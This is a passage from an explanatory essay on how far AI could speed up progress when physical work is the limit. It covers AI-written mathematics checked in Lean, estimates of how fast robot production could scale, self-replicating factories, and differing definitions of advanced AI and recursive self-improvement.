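Mathematics needs even less from the physical world than AI research does, so it gives some idea of how fast a science can move without experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to appear first in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the work, and warn that progress in messier fields could stay slow.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

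No laboratory science could produce and test hundreds of results so quickly, but people still have to do much of the checking. A valid Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so a person has to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Mathematicians also have to decide which results are new and which are important. If each manuscript took a specialist two weeks, all 722 would take about 28 years of work, though 100 specialists could finish in less than four months. Adding researchers would not shorten a drug trial that follows patients for a year.

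Mathematics needs no laboratories, but it also has unusually exact standards of proof, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. Legal reasoning needs no laboratory either, but its results are much harder to check. Mathematics therefore shows how fast AI can advance in a field with neither physical steps nor slow checks, and progress in most digital work is likely to be slower.

### How fast robot production could rise

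So far $p$, the physical input, has stayed fixed. With unlimited digital input, the first formula reduces to $Y = 2p$, so total output grows at the same rate as physical input. Even with a severe bottleneck, output could grow very fast if factories could double the number of capable robots every year.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), examines what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that demand soars at the end of 2027 and that human managers and workers run the expansion.

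| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly rate by the end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable because it starts from very few robots, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Output of robotic arms, a much older product, doubles about every eight years.

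Denain and Rivière looked at past surges in demand to see how much faster an industry can grow in an emergency. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Other cases fall well outside that range. The war in Ukraine raised the multiplier for worldwide production of small military drones only from 1.11 to 1.32, while the multiplier for American synthetic rubber went from about 1 to 4.65. Demand for robots that could replace workers might be larger than the demand in any of these cases, but wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks.

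The first delay is building new factories. A company can build one in six to nine months in China if money is no object, but usually needs two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The car industry already operates on a similar scale.

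The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so current production could supply

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000$$

humanoids a year if no other industry bought any. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025. Hands with many joints would need far more small reducers. Suppliers can expand, since reducers do not require the clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand soars. Cameras, batteries and bearings are already plentiful.

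At ten million humanoids a year, making one for each of 2 billion people who do physical work would take 200 years. If production started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take less than eight years, ignoring robots that wear out. The long-term effect of physical limits therefore depends much more on whether production keeps doubling than on how many robots exist in 2030.

### Robots that build robots

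Production could keep doubling if robots did the work of making more robots. Denain and Rivière leave this possibility out of their figures because it would matter only after companies had deployed many capable robots.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and fully automated factories could double their own number about once a year using roughly today's physical technology. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves, as bacteria do, in days or weeks.

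A one-year doubling time would mean 100% annual growth, far above even Bayesian Investor's 30%. The estimate for automated factories is reasonable as a description of what existing technology could do if every stage were automated. But the whole supply chain has to double, including mines, power stations and chip plants, and the slowest of these could become the new bottleneck. The robots must also be reliable enough to work without people standing by. Self-copying machines are much more speculative, since nobody has built anything like them for general manufacturing.

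### What forecasters mean by advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced AI often differ because they describe different achievements. In *The Adolescence of Technology* and earlier writing, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that has no body but can control laboratory equipment through a computer. Such a system could exist before any robot can clean a kitchen. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify whether this includes manual work.

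The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about "weakly general" AI that requires only tests a program can take on a computer. Another question also requires a system that could assemble a complicated model car if given suitable robot hands. Forecasters expect the second system several years after the first, but its written tests are also harder, so the robot task does not account for the whole gap.

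"Recursive self-improvement" is just as ambiguous. METR notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists, while others use it only for fully autonomous improvement or for growth that keeps accelerating. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether it has begun.

In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest main simulation, the growth explosion comes around 2060. These dates are compatible because Clark's forecast doesn't require robots, while the explosion requires machines to do every necessary task. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, factories would be making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year at the end of 2027. If output then doubled every nine months, it would reach about half a million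 a year by the end of 2028.
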